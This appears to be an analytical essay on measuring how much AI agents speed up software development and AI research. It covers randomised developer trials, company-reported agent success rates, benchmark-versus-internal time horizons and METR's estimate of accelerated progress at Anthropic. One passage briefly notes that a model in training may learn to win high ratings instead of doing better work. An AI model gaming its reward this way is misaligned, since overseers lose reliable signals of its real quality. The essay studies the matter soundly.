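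There is good reason to expect the gap to widen. Reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, needs a reward for each attempt. A program can supply millions of rewards by running tests or comparing answers, but it can't easily reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because people disagree about which directions are good and may not find out for months whether one was.

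Epoch AI's study of whether progress has sped up offers some evidence for this view. Progress accelerated on three of its four measures, which are mostly about programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to verify. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML's machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. But a program scores WeirdML too, so difficulty of checking can't be the reason. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their training on WeirdML's format, in which models have no outside tools. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

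The main reply is that checkability is a matter of degree. The reviewers in METR's 2025 study rejected code partly for bad formatting, which ordinary software can detect, and for missing tests, which a program can count. Documentation is harder to check, but a language model could compare it with the project's rules. METR wrote that the gap is less likely to be a fundamental barrier if models can judge such work well enough to supply the rewards. LMCA shows that even opinions about philosophical arguments can be turned into numerical scores if someone pays for the ratings.

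Some of these skills have improved quickly. METR found that between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about four months apart in 2025, the gains in the maintainers' reviews were mostly in code quality, which the benchmark's tests don't measure. Evaluation design went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" in about a year. Skills that training couldn't improve would probably not have changed that much.

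The reply is weaker for the kind of judgement that research needs most. A model that rates arguments less accurately than people do will pass its mistakes on to any model it trains, and a model in training may learn to get high ratings instead of doing better work. Human ratings avoid some of these problems, but they are slow and expensive. The best feedback on the decision about the training method comes from training the large model, which even a rich company can do only a few times a year. Developers can probably get models to write tidy, well-documented code long before they can collect enough examples of good and bad research decisions to train on.

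## Measuring how much AI speeds up developers

Even if AI makes no research decisions, it can speed up research by helping people work faster. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises people's output or speed. Researchers can measure it by watching people do their real jobs, where the work has to satisfy colleagues and not just an automatic test.

### How a randomised trial works

Simply comparing developers who use AI with those who don't can be misleading. Keen users may be better programmers to begin with, or may use AI only on tasks that suit it. In a randomised trial, developers list real tasks they need to do, and a computer decides at random whether they may use AI on each one. With enough tasks, the two sets should be about equally hard, so a difference in the average times is probably due to AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced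 Open-Source Developer Productivity*, define the effect as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A result of −50% means that tasks take half as long with AI, and +100% means that they take twice as long.

Developers have to describe each task before they know whether they can use AI. Earlier trials counted lines of code or finished code changes instead of using tasks defined in advance. With AI, both counts can rise even when developers get no more done, because the AI may write longer code or developers may split one job into several changes.

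### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues ran their trial for METR between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, on large open-source projects (software whose code is public). They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the tasks took them about two hours each. METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

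Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The table compares this result with what people expected, using a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before starting | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
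| Measured | 119 minutes |

Even after the trial, the developers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. They misjudged AI's effect although their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it). Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster.

The lower end of the interval is close to zero, so the trial is stronger evidence against the expected large speedup than for a large slowdown. The trial also tested tools that are now obsolete. A participant who works on the LessWrong website's code wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that a slowdown in early 2025 was believable, but that models had already improved so much that it was "much much harder to believe now".

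### Why good benchmark scores didn't mean faster work

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon was a record at the time, but under METR's formula it implies only a 35% chance of completing a two-hour task. That success rate doesn't account for the time a developer loses when the model fails. Suppose a developer can do a task by hand in 120 minutes, but first spends 40 minutes instructing an agent, waiting for it and checking the result. If the result is usable 35% of the time and worthless otherwise, the task takes 40 + 0.65 × 120 = 118 minutes on average, so the agent saves only two minutes. At a 20% success rate the task takes 136 minutes on average, and at 80% it takes 64.

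This shows that a model can score highly and still slow developers down, but it doesn't show what caused this slowdown. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible factors and found evidence that five contributed and that six did not, but they had too few tasks to be confident about any single factor.

AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. By contrast, one developer who had never used a certain feature of the version-control system Git thought that AI had saved three hours. Developers also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line of code supported an old version. Benchmarks largely remove this advantage by timing people who are new to the task.

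**Quality standards.** These projects are strict about style, tests and documentation. Every developer reported having to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. But developers spent about as long on corrections after a colleague's review whether or not they had used AI. If high standards slowed developers down, the delay came mainly before they submitted the code.

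Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 75% said they read every line of AI-written code. In the screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output, and 4% waiting for it. If a task takes 119 minutes with AI instead of 100, 9% is about 11 minutes, or just over half of the extra 19. Checking therefore explains a substantial part of the slowdown but not all of it, especially as AI should have saved some time on writing code.

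**Tool skill.** Lack of practice with Cursor does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but those who had slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Much longer experience might still have helped.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers (including 10 from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. The 10 returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change in time.

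Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers were now refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR they had held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another never completed any of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

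Leaving just a few tasks out of a trial can hide a speedup. If a developer has 10 two-hour tasks and AI halves the time for three of them, it saves three hours out of 20, or 15%. If the developer withholds those three, the trial measures no saving.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to estimate the size of this bias. AI saved developers about 12% of their time on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Under assumptions chosen to favour a high speedup, the overall estimate rose to about 20%, which is still modest. However, the trial data are little help in estimating the speedup for developers who refused to join, and they may have gained the most.

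### Running several agents at once

By the time of the follow-up, some developers were starting an agent on one task and working on another while they waited. This makes the time per task hard to define. For example, a developer might supervise three agents at once for two hours and finish three tasks that would each have taken two hours by hand. If the developer records a start and finish time for each task, each seems to have taken two hours and AI seems to have saved no time, even though the developer got three times as much done. If the developer divides the two hours among the tasks, each took 40 minutes and the speedup is threefold.

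Measuring a person's total output over a week would avoid this, but someone would have to judge how much each piece of work was worth. METR also considered assigning AI use by developer instead of by task, so that each person works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. Other options include shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay.

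### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Coding agents keep a transcript of each session, so researchers can study the agents' effect without asking developers to stop using them. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model was given a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. To measure the time actually spent, METR counted every 10-minute window in which the person typed a message, counting each window only once even if several agents were running.

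Dividing the first time by the second gave savings factors of about 1.5 to 13 for the seven people. The person with the highest factor ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

METR treats these factors as a soft upper limit on uplift, for several reasons. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of 34 human estimates, but most were too high. Long stretches of reading without typing would not be counted. People also use AI for work they would otherwise not bother to do. Such work made up about 47% of one staff member's estimated hours in a small sample, and Anthropic staff have put the share at 27%.

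The factor also applies only to the part of the day spent with the agent. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with Claude Code for four hours at a factor of four, then spends four hours in meetings. The researcher gets through 16 hours' worth of coding and four hours of meetings in an eight-hour day, so the overall factor is 20 / 8 = 2.5. That figure is right only if all the extra coding was worth doing. If the researcher would have done only four hours of coding without AI, the same work now takes five hours instead of eight, a factor of 8 / 5 = 1.6.

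METR took its definition of the savings factor from Anthropic. Anthropic had Claude assess 100,000 conversations and estimated that AI cut the time for a task by 80%, a factor of five. Epoch AI has adapted METR's method to code changes in OpenAI's Codex project, and warns that the time saved overstates the productivity gain, because some of the code might not have been worth writing without AI.

### Surveys and newer trials

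Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard much faster with AI, even though the project doesn't need one.

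Even the lower figures are open to doubt. METR got responses from only about 2% of the people it emailed. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

The pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in November, compared people using two different AI models, so no one had to work without AI. Everyone had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, a problem much like one in RE-Bench. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

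This comparison measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, not the total uplift from AI. The estimated time saved also depends on how quickly people were still improving. If those with Opus 4.6 had made almost no progress after the fifth hour, a slightly better solution from the other group could look like several hours saved. The task is also scored automatically, and agents do best on tasks of that kind.

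Company records cover many more people, though nobody assigns the tools at random. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that Microsoft engineers who started using such agents in early 2026 completed about 24% more code changes than they otherwise would have. The increase lasted throughout the four-month study. Most of these engineers could already use other AI tools, so the figure is the additional effect of agents. But a code change can be large or trivial, a problem METR avoided by fixing the tasks in advance.

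### How far this applies to AI research

A trial with open-source maintainers can show whether AI helps them finish their tasks sooner. AI researchers do a different job, so their speedup could be larger or smaller.

Much research code is new and only has to work for one experiment, so researchers more often work with unfamiliar code, and quality standards are often lower. Becker and colleagues say their 2025 results are consistent with large speedups on small, new projects. Staff at AI companies may also be more like the enthusiasts who refused to join the follow-up than the developers who stayed.

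Faster coding doesn't shorten the rest of a project. If an experiment takes two days to program and 14 days to run, halving the programming time saves one day out of 16. Other people's time can also limit how fast a project moves. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies and found that coding agents raised coding productivity, but total software output didn't rise as much. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision.

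Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that measured research output more directly. In the trial, 400 randomly chosen social science researchers who hadn't yet adopted coding agents received two months of Claude Code for free. Six months later, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to some. Alternatively, AI may make projects easier to start but not much easier to finish.

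## Comparing benchmark results with agents' work inside AI companies

AI companies can check which tasks their researchers give to agents and how often the agents finish them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published such figures in 2026. The figures cover work that somebody wanted done, so they are a more direct test than a benchmark of whether agents' abilities carry over to real research. But the mix of tasks keeps changing, and people outside the companies can't rerun the tasks.

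### Success rates at OpenAI

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at their tasks. The sample was whatever tasks people in the research organisation, including managers and infrastructure engineers, had delegated to the agents. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. It also dropped any point on its graph based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

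Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished with no human intervention:

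| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had updated its method, so these rates don't continue the September series. Success also varied with the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

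Leaving out uncertain outcomes can greatly distort the success rate. If agents complete 37 of 100 tasks, fail 43, and leave 20 that the classifier can't judge, the published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be between 37% and 57%.

An AI judge may also accept work that a researcher would not. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed for the November report complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. OpenAI had sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited these to people. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the main stage of training, for GPT-6.2 Astra.

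### What people choose to delegate

The success rate can rise because agents get better or because researchers get better at choosing which tasks to give them. OpenAI cautions that its figures don't separate the two.

Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and writing code to run finished models, and agents' success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for coding. If monitoring grows from 10% of the delegated tasks to 40%, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though the agents haven't improved. A similar shift in tasks may have contributed to the real increase, since OpenAI found that the use of agents for monitoring runs and for technical help grew notably between January and August.

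Changes in delegation can also hide progress, because people who trust agents more will try them on harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one request estimated to take a human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's time bands correct for tasks getting longer but not for tasks getting vaguer. A three-hour task in October may have been much less clearly specified than one in March.

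The rise from 23% to 46% is therefore good evidence that researchers got more finished work out of agents, but weaker evidence of how much the agents improved.

### The "automated research intern"

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

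The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. If each band is represented by its geometric midpoint, METR's formula with the typical slope of 0.6 fits all four rates in the table to within two percentage points. Extended to a task of three working days, the formula gives an unassisted success rate of about 13% in October, so an intern with that success rate would usually fail a three-day task if left to work alone. Such an agent can still complete some tasks that take days, and would complete more with help, which the phrase "under human direction" allows.

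OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases of AI R&D, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, using a classification developed by Epoch AI. Agents' output grew in every phase, but high-level planning, which people still do, remained a very small share of it.

### Counting activity

Both reports include measures of how much researchers use agents. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and OpenAI values usage at the prices it charges outside customers.

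| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily usage, median researcher | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily usage, 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |

The value of the median researcher's usage roughly quadrupled in two months, while running time less than doubled. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says the value may have risen partly because researchers switched to more expensive models and the models' behaviour changed. Neither figure measures the quality of the work, since an agent that runs all night and fails adds to both.

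The number of experiments per active experimenter is closer to research output. It reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. The count also treats all experiments alike, so it could stay high while work on the company's most capable model slowed down. On 7 August, new security rules restricted work on Astra, and in the following week the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models.

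OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. This suggests that researchers find agents very useful, though the question was hypothetical.

### Anthropic's code count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

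Anthropic's staff gave a lower estimate. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower still, and METR's surveys and trials give good reason to agree.

Anthropic also publishes success rates, which are much higher than OpenAI's but not comparable to them. Anthropic grouped tasks by how open-ended they were, not by how long they take a human, and an open-ended question can take 10 minutes to answer. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged whether each session had clearly succeeded without corrections.

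Anthropic also tested models' research judgement. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time. This is clear progress between models, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

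In the other test, agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The project was real research, but it gave the agents one of the main advantages of a benchmark, a score they could improve.

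### Naam's ratios

Naam's case against benchmark forecasts rests on comparing 80% time horizons inside OpenAI and Google with those implied by public benchmarks.

| Source of the benchmark horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index scores of matching models | 33 | 41 |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| The best models' index scores, as of 1 September | 133 | 177 |

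Dividing the 26.7-hour horizon in the last row by the ratios gives an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam takes the Google data from the model card Google published for Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic is missing because, in Naam's view, it hasn't published comparably detailed data.

The OpenAI ratio of 33 can be roughly rebuilt in three steps:

1. **Find the internal horizon.** METR's formula, fitted only to October's success rates of 46% and 35%, gives a 50% horizon of about two hours and 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This is close to Naam's 12 minutes.
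2. **Find the benchmark horizon.** Naam converts the model's score on the capability index (ECI) into a METR time horizon. If the internal horizon is 12 minutes, a ratio of 33 implies a converted horizon of 6.6 hours.
3. **Divide.** 6.6 hours is 396 minutes, and 396 / 12 = 33.

The 6.6-hour figure is plausible, because METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, and at recent doubling times the record would reach 6.6 hours in August or September. The 26.7-hour figure is much harder to believe, because it requires three doublings in about five months. The ratios of 133 and 177 also compare each company's agents with the best model from any company, so they partly measure which company is ahead, and the model-matched ratios are the ones worth testing.

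### Testing the ratio of 33

Naam responds to critics who say the capability index might not be the ideal measure. The index does add error. For example, Epoch AI revised GPT-6 Astra's score by three points, which corresponds to a horizon about 1.5 times as long at recent rates of progress. But that difference is far too small to explain a ratio of 33.

One can also compare the horizons without the index. According to Faisal, Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on TH2, roughly 18 times the internal 50% horizon of two hours and 13 minutes. This comparison assumes that most of OpenAI's agents were running on Astra in October. The gap is smaller than Naam's but still very large.

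Some delegated tasks are impossible. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to find the bug behind a bad result when there is no bug. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all tasks. With a slope of 0.6, this makes its measured 80% horizon a fifth as long, although its ability hasn't changed. The 50% horizon gets only about a third shorter. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

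This is a strong objection to using 80% horizons here, because researchers' work unavoidably includes impossible tasks, which benchmark designers try to remove. It would be weaker if impossible requests were rare among short tasks, which OpenAI could check by having people attempt a sample of the tasks that agents failed.

Kwa and colleagues timed people who were new to each task, while OpenAI's estimates may describe an employee who knows the code. If so, a task that takes the employee 12 minutes could take a contractor between one hour and three and a half hours, since METR's contractors took five to 18 times as long as its own maintainers. This alone would reduce the ratio from 33 to between two and seven.

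OpenAI's estimates could also be too high, as most of those in METR's transcript study were. In that case, agents' real horizon inside the company would be shorter than 12 minutes.

Researchers probably keep much of the work that they expect agents to fail at, which would make the internal horizon too long. They may also do easy two-minute jobs themselves, or give agents tasks that will probably fail because little is lost if they do, which would make it too short. Without better data, the direction of this selection bias is unclear, so it can't be used to defend the benchmark or strengthen Naam's case.

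Together, these adjustments could explain most of the gap. If human timings differ fivefold and 15% of tasks are impossible, the ratio of 18 at 50% success would fall to a little over two. Both adjustments are guesses, and nobody has measured either one at OpenAI. Naam's broader point still holds that benchmark horizons don't describe what agents can do unaided in a company, but the ratio of 33 isn't a good estimate of how much worse agents are at real research.

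### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

OpenAI's published rates for March and October allow a rough check, but the result depends on whether the success curve has the same slope in both months.

| Measure | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
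| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, slope of 0.6 | 40 minutes | 2 hours 33 minutes | 3.6 months |
| 80% horizon, slope of 0.6 | 8 minutes | 31 minutes | 3.6 months |

The 80% horizon hardly grew with separate slopes, which agrees with Naam, but with a shared slope it grew as fast as the horizon on TH2. The shared slope fits the rates to within two percentage points, so these four numbers aren't enough to tell which assumption is right. OpenAI's data on shorter tasks would help, because the 80% horizon is well below the two-hour minimum of these bands.

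The 50% horizon is more informative because it is close to the length of the tasks the rates describe. It doubled every 3.6 to 5 months, which is close to the benchmark trend. Some of that growth may come from changes in what researchers delegated, but these results show little sign that progress on real work has fallen far behind progress on benchmarks.

### What a fair comparison would need

The comparison should use the same model, scaffold and spending limit on both kinds of task, and the same method of measuring how long people take. A simple first step would be to run OpenAI's classifier on the METR tasks that have measured human times. If the classifier estimated 20 minutes for tasks that took METR's contractors two hours, OpenAI could multiply all its time bands by six.

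To deal with selection bias, researchers could list their upcoming tasks before deciding which to delegate, then randomly assign some to agents. Other researchers would attempt a sample of the same tasks without AI. Their failures would show how many tasks were impossible, and their times would replace the estimates. Judges would then grade all the work without knowing whether a person or an agent had done it.

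Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they expect of people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. This score can't be read as a success rate or converted into a time horizon. An AI company could go further by measuring how long people take on such tasks and publishing agents' success rates at several task lengths, including tasks short enough for agents to succeed 80% of the time.

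## Judging whether AI research as a whole has sped up

Agents now finish much more of the work that AI researchers give them, but AI companies' models could still be improving at almost the same rate as before. In autumn 2026, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating whether progress had sped up. It concluded that the rate of progress there had roughly doubled, but Anthropic has kept most of the key evidence secret.

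### Why faster coding has a smaller effect on progress

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training software uses that power. Researchers improve the software by having ideas and testing them, which takes labour and more computing power.

Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive, but the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before. If labour and computing power matter equally, AI software improves twice as fast. If better software accounts for half the growth in capability, and larger training runs for the other half, capability grows only 1.5 times as fast. A fourfold gain in coding alone would have even less effect, because coding is only part of researchers' work.

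Each further gain also takes more work, because researchers tend to make the easy improvements first. Companies used to make up for this by hiring people and buying chips. A company that progresses twice as fast uses up the easy improvements twice as fast, so it needs ever more help from AI to keep up that pace.

In METR's *Notes*, a page of informal research updates, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The true relationship between code and research output is unknown, but if output grew with the cube root of the amount of code, for example, eight times as much code would double it.

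### METR's investigation at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models, although METR didn't have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

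METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to AI companies if it criticised redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

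Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to METR, Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even someone who saw all of it might reach a different conclusion.

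### The estimate and the index behind it

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which suggests it wasn't unanimous.

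The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the latest internal models, and that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. A jump would matter less for forecasting than a faster trend, because there is no reason to expect another jump next year.

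METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. dprkay (2026), a LessWrong commenter, redraws METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and finds that a jump combined with a steeper trend fits quite well, with the trend after the jump 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as before. The commenter guesses that the rate of progress has only recently doubled and was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026. The graph can't settle this because it has so few models and such large error bars.

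*Over eight months of progress in two* raises the possibility that a larger training run explains Mythos's jump, but it guesses that training used about 10²⁷ operations, which is roughly in line with the long-term trend. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The 2024 speed-up at OpenAI that nostalgebraist describes could also contribute, since it would raise the earlier rate for the whole industry and make any later increase smaller by comparison.

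| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, METR's main estimate | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| A jump plus a steeper trend (dprkay) | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 also plausible) |

All of these figures are above 1, so progress has probably sped up on the tasks the index covers. The case for a full doubling is weaker and depends partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

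### What an index of benchmarks can't show

AECI combines benchmark scores, so its faster growth shows that Anthropic has become quicker at raising them. Raising them takes real research, which makes the index useful evidence about the pace of at least some of Anthropic's work. But it can't show that the gains transfer to work unlike the benchmarks, and using it to argue that benchmark scores predict real research ability would be circular.

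Suppose a company has half its researchers stop teaching models to plan projects and start teaching them to solve programming problems that are scored automatically. Its index might then grow twice as fast even though the company's research as a whole had not sped up.

*Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's. dprkay points out that people design new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and developers train models in response to the benchmarks, so scores may tend to form straight lines whatever the underlying progress. METR cautions that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that their link to broader real-world capability is uncertain.

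It would help to measure how much less computing power a training run now needs for the same result (algorithmic efficiency). METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommended in the spring that Anthropic track figures like this. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress during its autumn investigation, but those estimates are redacted. This measure would still depend partly on benchmarks if the "same result" were a benchmark score.

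### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. Cotra reports that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are also redacted.

nostalgebraist proposes a different explanation, based on the earlier doubling at OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, because they weren't good enough in 2024. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had begun training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic may have sped up a year later for the same reason.

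This explanation fits the public data well. If reasoning models had doubled Anthropic's speed and AI had doubled it again, progress there might now be four times as fast as the original trend, but each company seems to have sped up only once. Anthropic's continued fast progress doesn't settle the question either, since OpenAI's faster rate also lasted after 2024.

METR's interviews offer some support for both sides. dprkay counts 11 researchers quoted in the report, two of whom mentioned hiring as a major factor. Another researcher favored a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. But METR also saw internal data on what the models were doing, which nostalgebraist did not. The 80% figure is therefore worth taking seriously, but it is harder for outsiders to check than the speed-up itself.

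AI could account for most of the acceleration without working autonomously. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

### Cotra's calculation

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' productivity by much more than that. Cotra estimates the productivity increase in two steps.

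The first is to separate better software from larger training runs. If the old rate of capability growth was 1, with software and training runs each contributing 0.5, and training runs keep growing as before, then software has to contribute 1.5 to double the overall rate. It therefore has to improve three times as fast. If software originally contributed two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. These figures match Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

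The second step is to work out how much labour this takes. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard way for economists to combine two inputs:

speed of software progress ∝ L^0.5 × K^0.5

L is researchers' labour, including AI's contribution, and K is the computing power for experiments. If K stays the same, making software progress s times as fast takes s² times as much labour. Doubling the speed takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

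Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 25% more research effort than the last, and the company used to keep up a pace of two doublings a year by adding people and chips. With AI, it now achieves four. After one year it is two doublings ahead of where it would have been without AI, so the next doubling takes 1.25², or about 1.56, times as much effort. If all the extra effort has to come from labour, the labour uplift has to grow by a factor of 1.56², or about 2.4. An uplift of four would have to become almost 10 to keep progress at twice the old speed.

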